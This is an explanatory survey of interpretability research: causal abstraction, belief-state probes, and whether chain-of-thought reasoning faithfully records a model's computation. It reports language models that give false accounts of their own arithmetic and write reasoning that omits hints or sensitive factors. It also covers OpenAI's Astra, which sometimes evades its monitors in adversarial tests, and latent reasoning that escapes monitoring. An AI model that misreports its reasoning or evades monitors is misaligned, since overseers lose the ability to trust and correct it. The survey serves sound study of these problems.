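| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of these rows give the same chance for the next digit but different chances for the one after it. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose information it needs to predict later digits.

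Because the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, called a simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents no information. After the digits 1 and 0, the point is halfway along the side between Zero and One. After another 1, it moves to the Toss corner.

The corners of this triangle could be the same three directions as before, 120° apart, with the probabilities as strengths. The point (0, 0) would then mean that all three states are equally likely, whereas in the earlier example it could mean that no feature was present. The activations are identical, so only how the rest of the network uses them could show which meaning is right.

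Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of such processes. For one three-state process, the belief states should in theory form a fractal pattern inside the triangle. They used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional activations that matched this pattern, and found one. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. For another process, distances between activations matched distances between belief states far better than they matched distances between next-digit predictions (an R² of 0.95 against 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match). They had to combine the activations from all layers to see this.

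*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reported similar shapes in six ordinary language models, with up to nine billion parameters, that had not been trained for the task. The models were given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, 30 of them newly designed, and had to work out each process from the letters alone. Linear probes trained on 1,000 late positions and tested on 4,000 others recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

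The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with the corresponding part from a different sequence. In the last third of the layers, this shifted the model's predictions to fit the new belief state, often about as closely as its normal predictions fitted the true one. Inserting a random belief state instead did not bring the predictions closer to those implied by the other sequence's belief state.

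These results have limits. The researchers chose processes that the models could already predict well. For three of the four families of processes, probes did surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, so part of the high R² doesn't come from tracking the full process. For one process, Qwen3.5-9B's R² dropped from 0.88 to 0.64 when the test positions came from a separate stretch of the sequence. A belief state also contains the prediction for the next letter, and that part alone might explain why the interventions changed the output. Balcells and colleagues say they don't know whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

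### Exact descriptions without natural sentences

The exact mathematical description of a belief state consists of its probabilities and the rule for updating them. With three named states, a belief state is also easy to put into words. For example, after the digit 1, a coin toss is twice as likely to come next as a fixed 0. With 1,000 states, an exact description in words would have to list 1,000 probabilities, and if the states had no names, the list would mean little to most people.

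A researcher who knows probability theory could still understand such a network well. She could calculate its next belief state, predict its output and check her account by moving the point. She would know the procedure the network follows, which is what Creel calls functional transparency. The update rule has only two steps, whereas the complete formula for a language model, though also exact, has billions of terms. If transparency required a separate, sentence-like item, as the argument from missing symbols claims, the network would be opaque even to this researcher.

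A network's activations can help explain a refusal to a loan applicant if they represent concepts she understands. Suppose the lender's network represents each applicant as a point in a triangle whose corners mean "repays on time", "repays late" and "never repays". Without the missed repayment, her probabilities would be 70%, 20% and 10%. With it, they are 50%, 30% and 20%. The lender can tell her this without mentioning triangles or hidden units. If the corners matched no concept she has, she would learn nothing from equally exact numbers about why he refused her. Somebody would first have to find out what the corners stand for, and researchers often don't know that when language models process ordinary text.

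## Matching a network to a symbolic algorithm

Researchers who don't know what a network's directions stand for can write down a procedure that would solve the task, then test whether the network carries it out. If it does, people can read the procedure, and some of the network's states may function as the procedure's variables even though the network has no built-in symbols.

A network can give the same answers as an algorithm without implementing it. The clock and pizza networks, for example, produce the same sums by different methods. Matching states one by one is not enough either. Somebody could label a wall clock's position at 1:00 "read 1, 2 and 3", at 1:01 "store 3" and at 1:02 "output 6", but the clock would not be adding anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers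 that implementing a computation takes more than a mapping between states. Geiger, Harding and Icard require the causes to match too, so changing a state of the system should produce the result the procedure would give after the corresponding change.

### Moving a sum from one run to another

This relation is called causal abstraction. To define it, we describe both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, with a rule that computes each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule and fixes the variable's value. We also need a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i:

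τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value with the value it had on a different input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we propose that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If we move S from the second run into the first, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if some state in the network carries S, moving that state should also make the network output 12.

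A single output of 12 is weak evidence, though. A network that first adds b and c would have 11 as its intermediate result in the second run, and 1 + 11 is also 12. Using (10, 20, 30) as the second input distinguishes the two, because adding a and b first gives 30 + 3 = 33, while adding b and c first gives 1 + 50 = 51. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's. On some pairs the swap shouldn't change the output, so a network that ignores the swap can still match the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) focuses on pairs where the swap should change the output.

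### Searching for S in a rotated space

The state that carries S can span several units. In this made-up network, hidden unit H₁ is 0.8S − 0.6c, H₂ is 0.6S + 0.8c, and the output is 0.2H₁ + 1.4H₂, which always equals a + b + c.

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 3.6 | 10.2 | 15 |
| First run, with H₁ from the second | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| First run, with H₂ from the second | 0.6 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
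| First run, with S moved along a rotated axis | 5.4 | 7.8 | 12 |

Moving either unit gives the wrong answer. But we can describe the same activations with rotated axes, R₁ = 0.8H₁ + 0.6H₂ and R₂ = −0.6H₁ + 0.8H₂. The first run is then at (3, 3) and the second at (9, 6). Replacing the first run's R₁ with the second's gives (9, 3), and rotating back gives the last row of the table.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. It performs interchanges on many pairs of inputs and adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure how often the outputs match on new pairs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect matches for two yes-or-no variables. One recorded whether two items were equal, and the other whether one word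 entailed another, as "dog" entails "animal". The entailment state turned out to consist of smaller states for the identities of the words, so it was less like a single variable than it had seemed. The equality state could not be broken down this way. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the search to also learn how many dimensions a variable occupies, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

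### Whether the loan network contains line 1

The same test works on the three-input loan network. The lender's list amounts to refusing anyone who has missed a repayment, then approving anyone else with a good income or a steady job. An interchange keeps one applicant's income and job but gives her another's repayment record. The eight possible applicants form 64 ordered pairs, and the swap changes the list's decision in 24 of them.

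| What the lender moves in the network | Matches in all 64 pairs | Matches in the 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Unit A | 36 | 11 |
| Unit B | 48 | 13 |
| The direction 0.85B − 0.53A | 62 | 24 |

One direction nearly corresponds to line 1, though neither unit does. One of the two failures involves two applicants with clean records, one with only a steady job and the other with only a good income. If the lender copies the value along this direction from the first applicant to the second, the second applicant's output falls from 3 to about 2.4, and the network refuses her although the list would approve her. The direction carries a little information about income and jobs as well as repayments.

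Strictly speaking, 62 out of 64 is a failure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing by definition, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. For large language models, Millière and Buckner describe the realistic aim as approximate causal abstraction, which has looser criteria for a match.

### Networks that learned to count

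In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested whether networks would develop something like a counter without being taught number symbols. Each network read between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. It then had to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by a token that ends the sequence. The training data left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. Some of the networks were recurrent, which means they read one token at a time and carry forward a hidden state. The others were small transformers, which can look back at all earlier tokens. The researchers trained the networks to over 99% accuracy before analysing them.

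The recurrent networks were compared with two programs. The "Up-Down" program keeps one count, which goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response, and stops when the count reaches zero. The "Up-Up" program counts demonstration tokens and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both programs also track which phase they are in.

The programs predict different results from an interchange. Suppose one run has seen four demonstration tokens and responded once, and another has seen seven and responded twice. Moving the Up-Down count from the second run into the first should make the network produce five more responses. Moving the Up-Up program's demonstration count instead should make it produce six more, because the first run has already produced one of the seven.

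When the demonstration and response tokens were different, the recurrent networks matched Up-Down better than Up-Up. Single units were misleading here too. In one network, the activations of two units rose and fell with the count, but moving them produced the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time.

The match was also graded. Interchanges failed more often when the numbers were large and when the two counts were far apart, whereas a counter in a computer program transfers 17 as reliably as 2. People show similar effects of size and distance in many number tasks. Grant and colleagues call the variables "symbol-like" because the match is graded. They also point out that both the networks and the alignment search were trained more on small numbers, so part of the effect may come from the method. Networks with larger hidden states tended to match better.

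When the same token was used for both demonstrations and responses, rotations gave a poor match for one type of recurrent network. The researchers then allowed any invertible linear map, so the axes no longer had to be at right angles. Accuracy rose above 95% for Up-Down, but also for Up-Up.

The network that adds three numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody proposes that it first computes D = a + b − c and then adds 2c. D is 3 on (4, 5, 6), so moving it into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 3 + 6 = 9. No rotation produces the right result for every pair. With slanted axes, we can use D and c as the coordinates, replace only D and get the right result every time. Both procedures then fit perfectly, because each one's variables are linear combinations of the other's. In the same way, the Up-Down count during the response phase is the difference between the two Up-Up counts. Linear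 maps didn't make every program fit, however, and another one reached only 72% and 89% on the two versions of the task.

At each step, the small transformers recomputed the answer from all the earlier tokens instead of keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues proved that transformers with too few attention layers have to do this. Two networks can therefore count equally well even if only one of them stores a count that a researcher could intervene on.

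### Many explanations for one small network

The slanted axes made two procedures fit one network, but several can fit even without slanted axes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A procedure for XOR might check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another might check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" holds. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that were shallow enough for their network to implement.

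One search started from just two candidate algorithms. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy. The other search started from circuits, the parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. There were 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings as logic gates each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.

These totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Since there are only two algorithms, most of the 159 explanations must differ in where the variables are or how to read them. Those differences are a problem for someone who wants to repair a particular part of the network, but less so for someone who only wants to know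 the procedure. Finding two different algorithms that both fit perfectly is a problem for both people.

When the researchers then enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from eight to 3,700 when they started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

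These networks were all tiny, and their tasks were simple logic. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so we don't know how many explanations would fit its behavior. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

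### A map that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the map between network and algorithm. Rotations and linear maps assume that a network encodes variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. If the map can be any invertible function, however complicated, then any network matches any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

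1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The order of the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the network's layers.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If every input has its own activations, the combined state after a swap identifies the two inputs its parts came from. A complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table, sending each combination to activations that lead to whatever the algorithm would have output. Such a map would raise the loan network's matches from 62 to 64, but a similar map would do the same for almost any other procedure that makes the same eight decisions.

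The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models of four sizes before training, when their weights were random. It also matched, less than perfectly, the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. In these cases the map must have supplied the procedure. In a simpler task, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks.

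Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. Researchers learn nothing from a match if they allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, as the circles for days of the week suggest.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested one language model at several points in its training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear result look more informative, but they said they couldn't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

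In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead. They trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the man" would go with "is" and "the woman" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet the interchange had a strong effect. The map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separated male from female subjects and one that pushed the verb towards singular or plural. They call such a combination a parasite feature, and prove that a linear map can always create one if the two directions exist and the first separates the inputs clearly enough. Rotations can do so too, under stricter conditions.

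The paper's other case is the carry rule, which a researcher might well propose. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, but not when they add 18 and 11. If the model does the same, moving "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations didn't reliably produce this change, but a map that allowed slanted axes in just two dimensions did. However, removing those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence against a carry variable at that location, but it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part and the model might represent the carry in some non-linear way.

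### New inputs and simpler accounts

A map that has only memorised matches should fail on new inputs. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible map's accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction provide the best setting for examining what counts as implementing a computation. Testing on new inputs deals with memorised matches, but the parasite features also worked on held-out inputs, so new examples of the same kind are too easy a test. The removal experiment was more revealing because it tested whether the network needed the state during normal operation.

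Another way to exclude bad matches is to prefer simpler ones. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations by their description length as well as their faithfulness. If the length of the map counts too, an answer key with an entry for every pair of inputs would score much worse than a single rotation. Description length is therefore good for excluding extreme cases, but it helps less when explanations are close in length. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation for having one more part than an entirely different one, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, which makes them a poor model of what people find simple.

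Some researchers would accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. The comparison is weaker for the carry variable, because the rival explanations make different predictions about the effect of removing two dimensions.

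### What "the network implements this rule" can mean

The sentence can express claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the network gives the same outputs as the rule, which is true of the loan network and the lender's list. A stronger claim is that interventions on the network also have the effects the rule predicts. That claim is incomplete until someone specifies which inputs and interventions it covers, what kind of map connects the network to the rule, and how often the two must agree. *Position* (2026) asks researchers to state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims about a network.

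*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention does not settle where the network represents each variable. A claim about location therefore needs a separate set of coordinates for each variable. The strongest claim adds that the network relies on those states in its ordinary operation, a condition the carry variable did not meet. None of these claims implies that the rule is the only one that fits.

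The lender could make a fairly strong claim about line 1, since moving one direction in the network has the effect the list predicts in nearly every pair. Such a claim would be more useful for the network with 300 inputs, where nobody can test every applicant. A rule that had passed such tests there would predict decisions the lender had never checked, and a wrong prediction would show him where the rule stops applying.

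These tests also bear on the fourth step of the argument from missing symbols, the claim that learned networks contain no separate, sentence-like items. The count in a recurrent network is not a sentence, but researchers can move it from one run to another, where it usually keeps its meaning and combines with the rest of the state in a regular way, much as a symbol would. If researchers may use any map, they can redescribe almost every network as computing with symbols, so Chalmers's condition for a truly subsymbolic system is useful only if the allowed maps are limited. When only rotations are allowed, some of the counting networks come close to having a symbol for number, while the small transformers solve the same task without a running count.

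## Written reasoning as a record of what a model computes

Researchers have to propose a procedure and test it to find out how a network counts, but a language model will describe its own procedure on request. Many models also write pages of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Its separate sentences lead to a conclusion, so it looks like the kind of record that learned networks supposedly can't provide, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did.

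### Text a model needs and text that justifies

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes activations once through a fixed number of layers. It then adds the token to the text and reads the longer text at the next step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written text. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore use the text as working memory.

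Text that a model writes after its answer can only describe or justify that answer. The same may be true of text written before the answer, if the model could have answered without writing it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a common definition of faithfulness, the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. A justification is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. When a model needs the text to reach its answer, the text is itself part of that process. For such text to be faithful, the answer must depend on the written steps in the way they suggest, and the text must not omit other factors that made a large difference.

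Researchers can test the first condition by editing the text. Suppose a model has to work out (36 + 59) × 3 and writes "36 + 59 = 95", and a researcher changes 95 to 85 before letting it continue. If the model relies on the written sum, it should answer 255 instead of 285. An answer of 285 is harder to interpret, because the model may have kept the right sum in its activations or noticed the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes this test, which checks whether the text constrains what follows, from tests that remove text to check whether the model needs it.

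An answer of 255 would also count against the fourth step of the argument from missing symbols. The sentence "36 + 59 = 85" is a separate item, and it would have produced the answer. It is part of the system that did the calculation, even though it is outside the weights and activations.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared what a model wrote about its reasoning with what it computed. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Making a graph involves four steps:

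1. Train a replacement for the units in the model's layers. It has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time, and many have a meaning that people can describe.
2. Run the replacement on the prompt and add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever its activations differ from the original model's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
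4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skips Texas. To check the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

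Nobody can interpret the graph's error nodes. The replacement copies what the original model's attention heads do, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. It also doesn't explain why a feature stayed inactive. Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention supports it. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

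The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. The first approximates the sum, as features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The second determines the last digit, as a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it had reached that answer. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. But when the researchers made a graph for the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

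Claude's account was right that the model combined the 6 and the 9 separately. The feature for this combination is also active in texts that have little to do with arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded around 1960, it helps the model predict that the year is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the rest of Claude's account. The graph is too incomplete to prove that the model didn't carry, but the approximate path makes carrying unnecessary.

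Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but its own way of adding came from adjustments to its weights, and nothing made the explanation match the method. Claude's explanation resembles those of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings with reasons an outsider might have guessed. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because every line of Claude's explanation is correct.

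The same thing can happen in text that comes before the answer. On one problem, Claude's written steps did match the graph, which showed that it found the square root of 0.64 by working out the square root of 64. But another problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, by 5. The prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. It had picked a step that led to the user's answer, much like the imagined AlphaGo that shows only lines of play that agree with its evaluation.

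Lindsey and colleagues also varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's written steps changed to reach whatever answer the user suggested, while in the square root problem Claude always reached the correct answer. This second check requires no access to activations, so researchers can apply it to many more models and questions.

### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer or a set of examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention the cues. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of the naive picture in which the question leads to the explanation and the explanation leads to the answer. The results contradict that picture because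 the cues affected the answers by another route.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Companies have since trained reasoning models, which learn to write at length before answering because this helps them answer correctly. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when hints had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

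Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that option, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's number of active parameters had almost no relation to its rate.

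DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Comparing the results with a second way of classifying the same texts shows that the definition matters a great deal.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
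|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method searched for key phrases first, so a text that merely mentioned the professor could pass. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might mention the professor's opinion and then give an independent argument for the same option, which would pass the phrase search but not the judge's test. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used.

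Whether a person learns of the hint's influence also depends on which part of the output they read. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a lender used such a model and sent applicants only its final answer, the applicants could miss an influence that was plain in the reasoning.

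### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that these experiments don't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an incomplete one. A network's computation is spread over many units, so any written explanation must leave some of it out. The steps it does include may still have contributed to the answer.

They tested this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has directly from the effect it has through the text. To do so, researchers combine a question with text that the model wrote for a different version of the question. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

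| Question | Text written for | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | The question without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | The question without the hint | 40% |
| Without the hint | The question with the hint | 60% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old text raises the probability by 30 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original question but inserting the text the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it by 50 points, which is the indirect effect. In the real experiments on three small models, the indirect effect of a professor's opinion was clearly above zero in every case, even though the texts didn't mention the professor.

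Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many texts for each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. Extra attempts hardly raised the three small models' chances of mentioning hints in attached data or in the formatting. The language model used to detect mentions of hints was unreliable, finding only 31% of the mentions that people found. However, two of the other tests gave similar results when the researchers kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

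These results show that a text can omit a hint without being a mere rationalisation, but they don't show that such a text is a good record. A text that carries a hint's influence without mentioning the hint meets the first condition for faithfulness but fails the second. Suppose a language model tells an applicant about her income and job but omits the missed repayment that decided the case. Whether we call the explanation incomplete or unfaithful, she can't contest the decision properly, even if the model would have mentioned the repayment in one of 16 other attempts.

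### Tasks that require writing

The hints in most of these experiments were easy to use. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, so the suggestion can easily go unmentioned. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what happens when the hint is hard to use.

METR's researchers gave models maths problems that the models couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation or a brainteaser. For each clue, the researchers measured how confidently a model could work out the answer without writing out its reasoning.

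METR counted a text as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This text meets the standard because a reader can follow the calculation, even though the stated source of the numbers is false. Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without writing, METR found three that plausibly failed. Under the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

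The researchers also asked another model to read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and to decide whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. The setting favoured detection, however, because METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on clues, and kept only clues the models could nearly always solve when they wrote out their reasoning. Each clue also determined the whole answer, whereas many real influences only make one answer somewhat more likely.

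Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied influences of the second kind in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They point out that a model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. For example, it might have to convert a patient's laboratory results into familiar units in writing, but her age could then affect the diagnosis within a single pass through the layers. The text would be necessary for the answer but wouldn't need to mention her age.

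To measure such omissions, they compare how often a model reaches the right diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. Suppose it does so in 60% of runs with the fact and 45% without it. At least 15 of every 60 correct answers, or 25%, must have depended on the fact. If the reasoning mentions the fact's influence in only 5% of the correct answers, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the reasoning mentions it in at least 25% of them. They count written reasoning as necessary if the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it.

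On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of such correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never wrote that either factor had influenced the answer. As with the invented résumés, this method shows that a factor affected some decisions in a group, but it can't identify which ones. The experiments used four models from two families and tested ordinary diagnosis rather than deliberate misbehaviour.

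These results are compatible with METR's. In METR's hard cases, a model had to write to use the clue, and its steps nearly always appeared in the text. In the medical cases, it had to write to reach the diagnosis, but the patient's sex could affect the diagnosis without being written down. Bürger and colleagues expect text to become reliable when a model has to devote enough consecutive steps to the factor in question, but this is still a hypothesis. If they are right, a model's text is more likely to reveal a long calculation about an applicant's debts than a slight prejudice about her address.

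### Reasoning in vectors

Korbak and colleagues, from several competing AI companies, universities and research institutes, recommended that developers monitor written reasoning while they still could. They thought monitoring was less dependable when a model merely tends to write out its reasoning than when it has to, and warned that training could weaken monitoring in both cases. A model rewarded only for correct answers might drift away from ordinary language, and one rewarded for reasoning that looks good might write text that reflects its decisions less accurately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed tracking the text's legibility separately from its coverage, which is how much of the relevant reasoning it contains.

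In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could sometimes escape detection in adversarial tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller report, which calls the change "a substantial decrease". OpenAI noted that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Gizmodo pointed out that Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had helped write the 2025 warning.

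Around the same time, Fortune (2026) reported concern about Astra's use of looped transformers. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A model that goes through 50 layers four times can take 200 successive steps between one token and the next, so fewer calculations have to pass through the text. The experts Fortune cited feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of the steps. They weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

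Some experimental models can do part of their reasoning without writing it down. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues described a language model that can take the vector (a list of activations) from its last layer and use it as the next input, instead of choosing a token. A token records only one choice from a vocabulary of, for example, 100,000, whereas a vector may contain thousands of numbers. The vector could carry forward the chances that an applicant repays on time, repays late or never repays, most of which would be lost if the model wrote only the word "late".

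A model that can reason in vectors still needs working memory for long calculations, but it doesn't have to keep that memory in words. If it writes no sentences, researchers cannot edit one to see whether the answer changes. They could still intervene on the vectors or train probes on them, but they would have to translate the vectors into words before they could read the reasoning as an argument.

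## Translating inner states into sentences

A useful translation of a model's activations would have to include more than their topics. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers used this example to argue for propositional interpretability, which interprets models in terms of whole propositions. A list of features from a sparse autoencoder might also include "don't", but it wouldn't show what "don't" applies to.

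A translation has to give the model's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself. Suppose a language model that assesses loans represents the proposition that lenders often refuse people from a certain group. The model might believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. Believing it could be accurate and harmless, but a model that had it as a goal would be aiming at discrimination.

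### A log of thoughts

The long-term aim that Chalmers set for this research is thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of a system's computation and list the system's attitudes as they change. His example is a chess program, whose log might contain these entries:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
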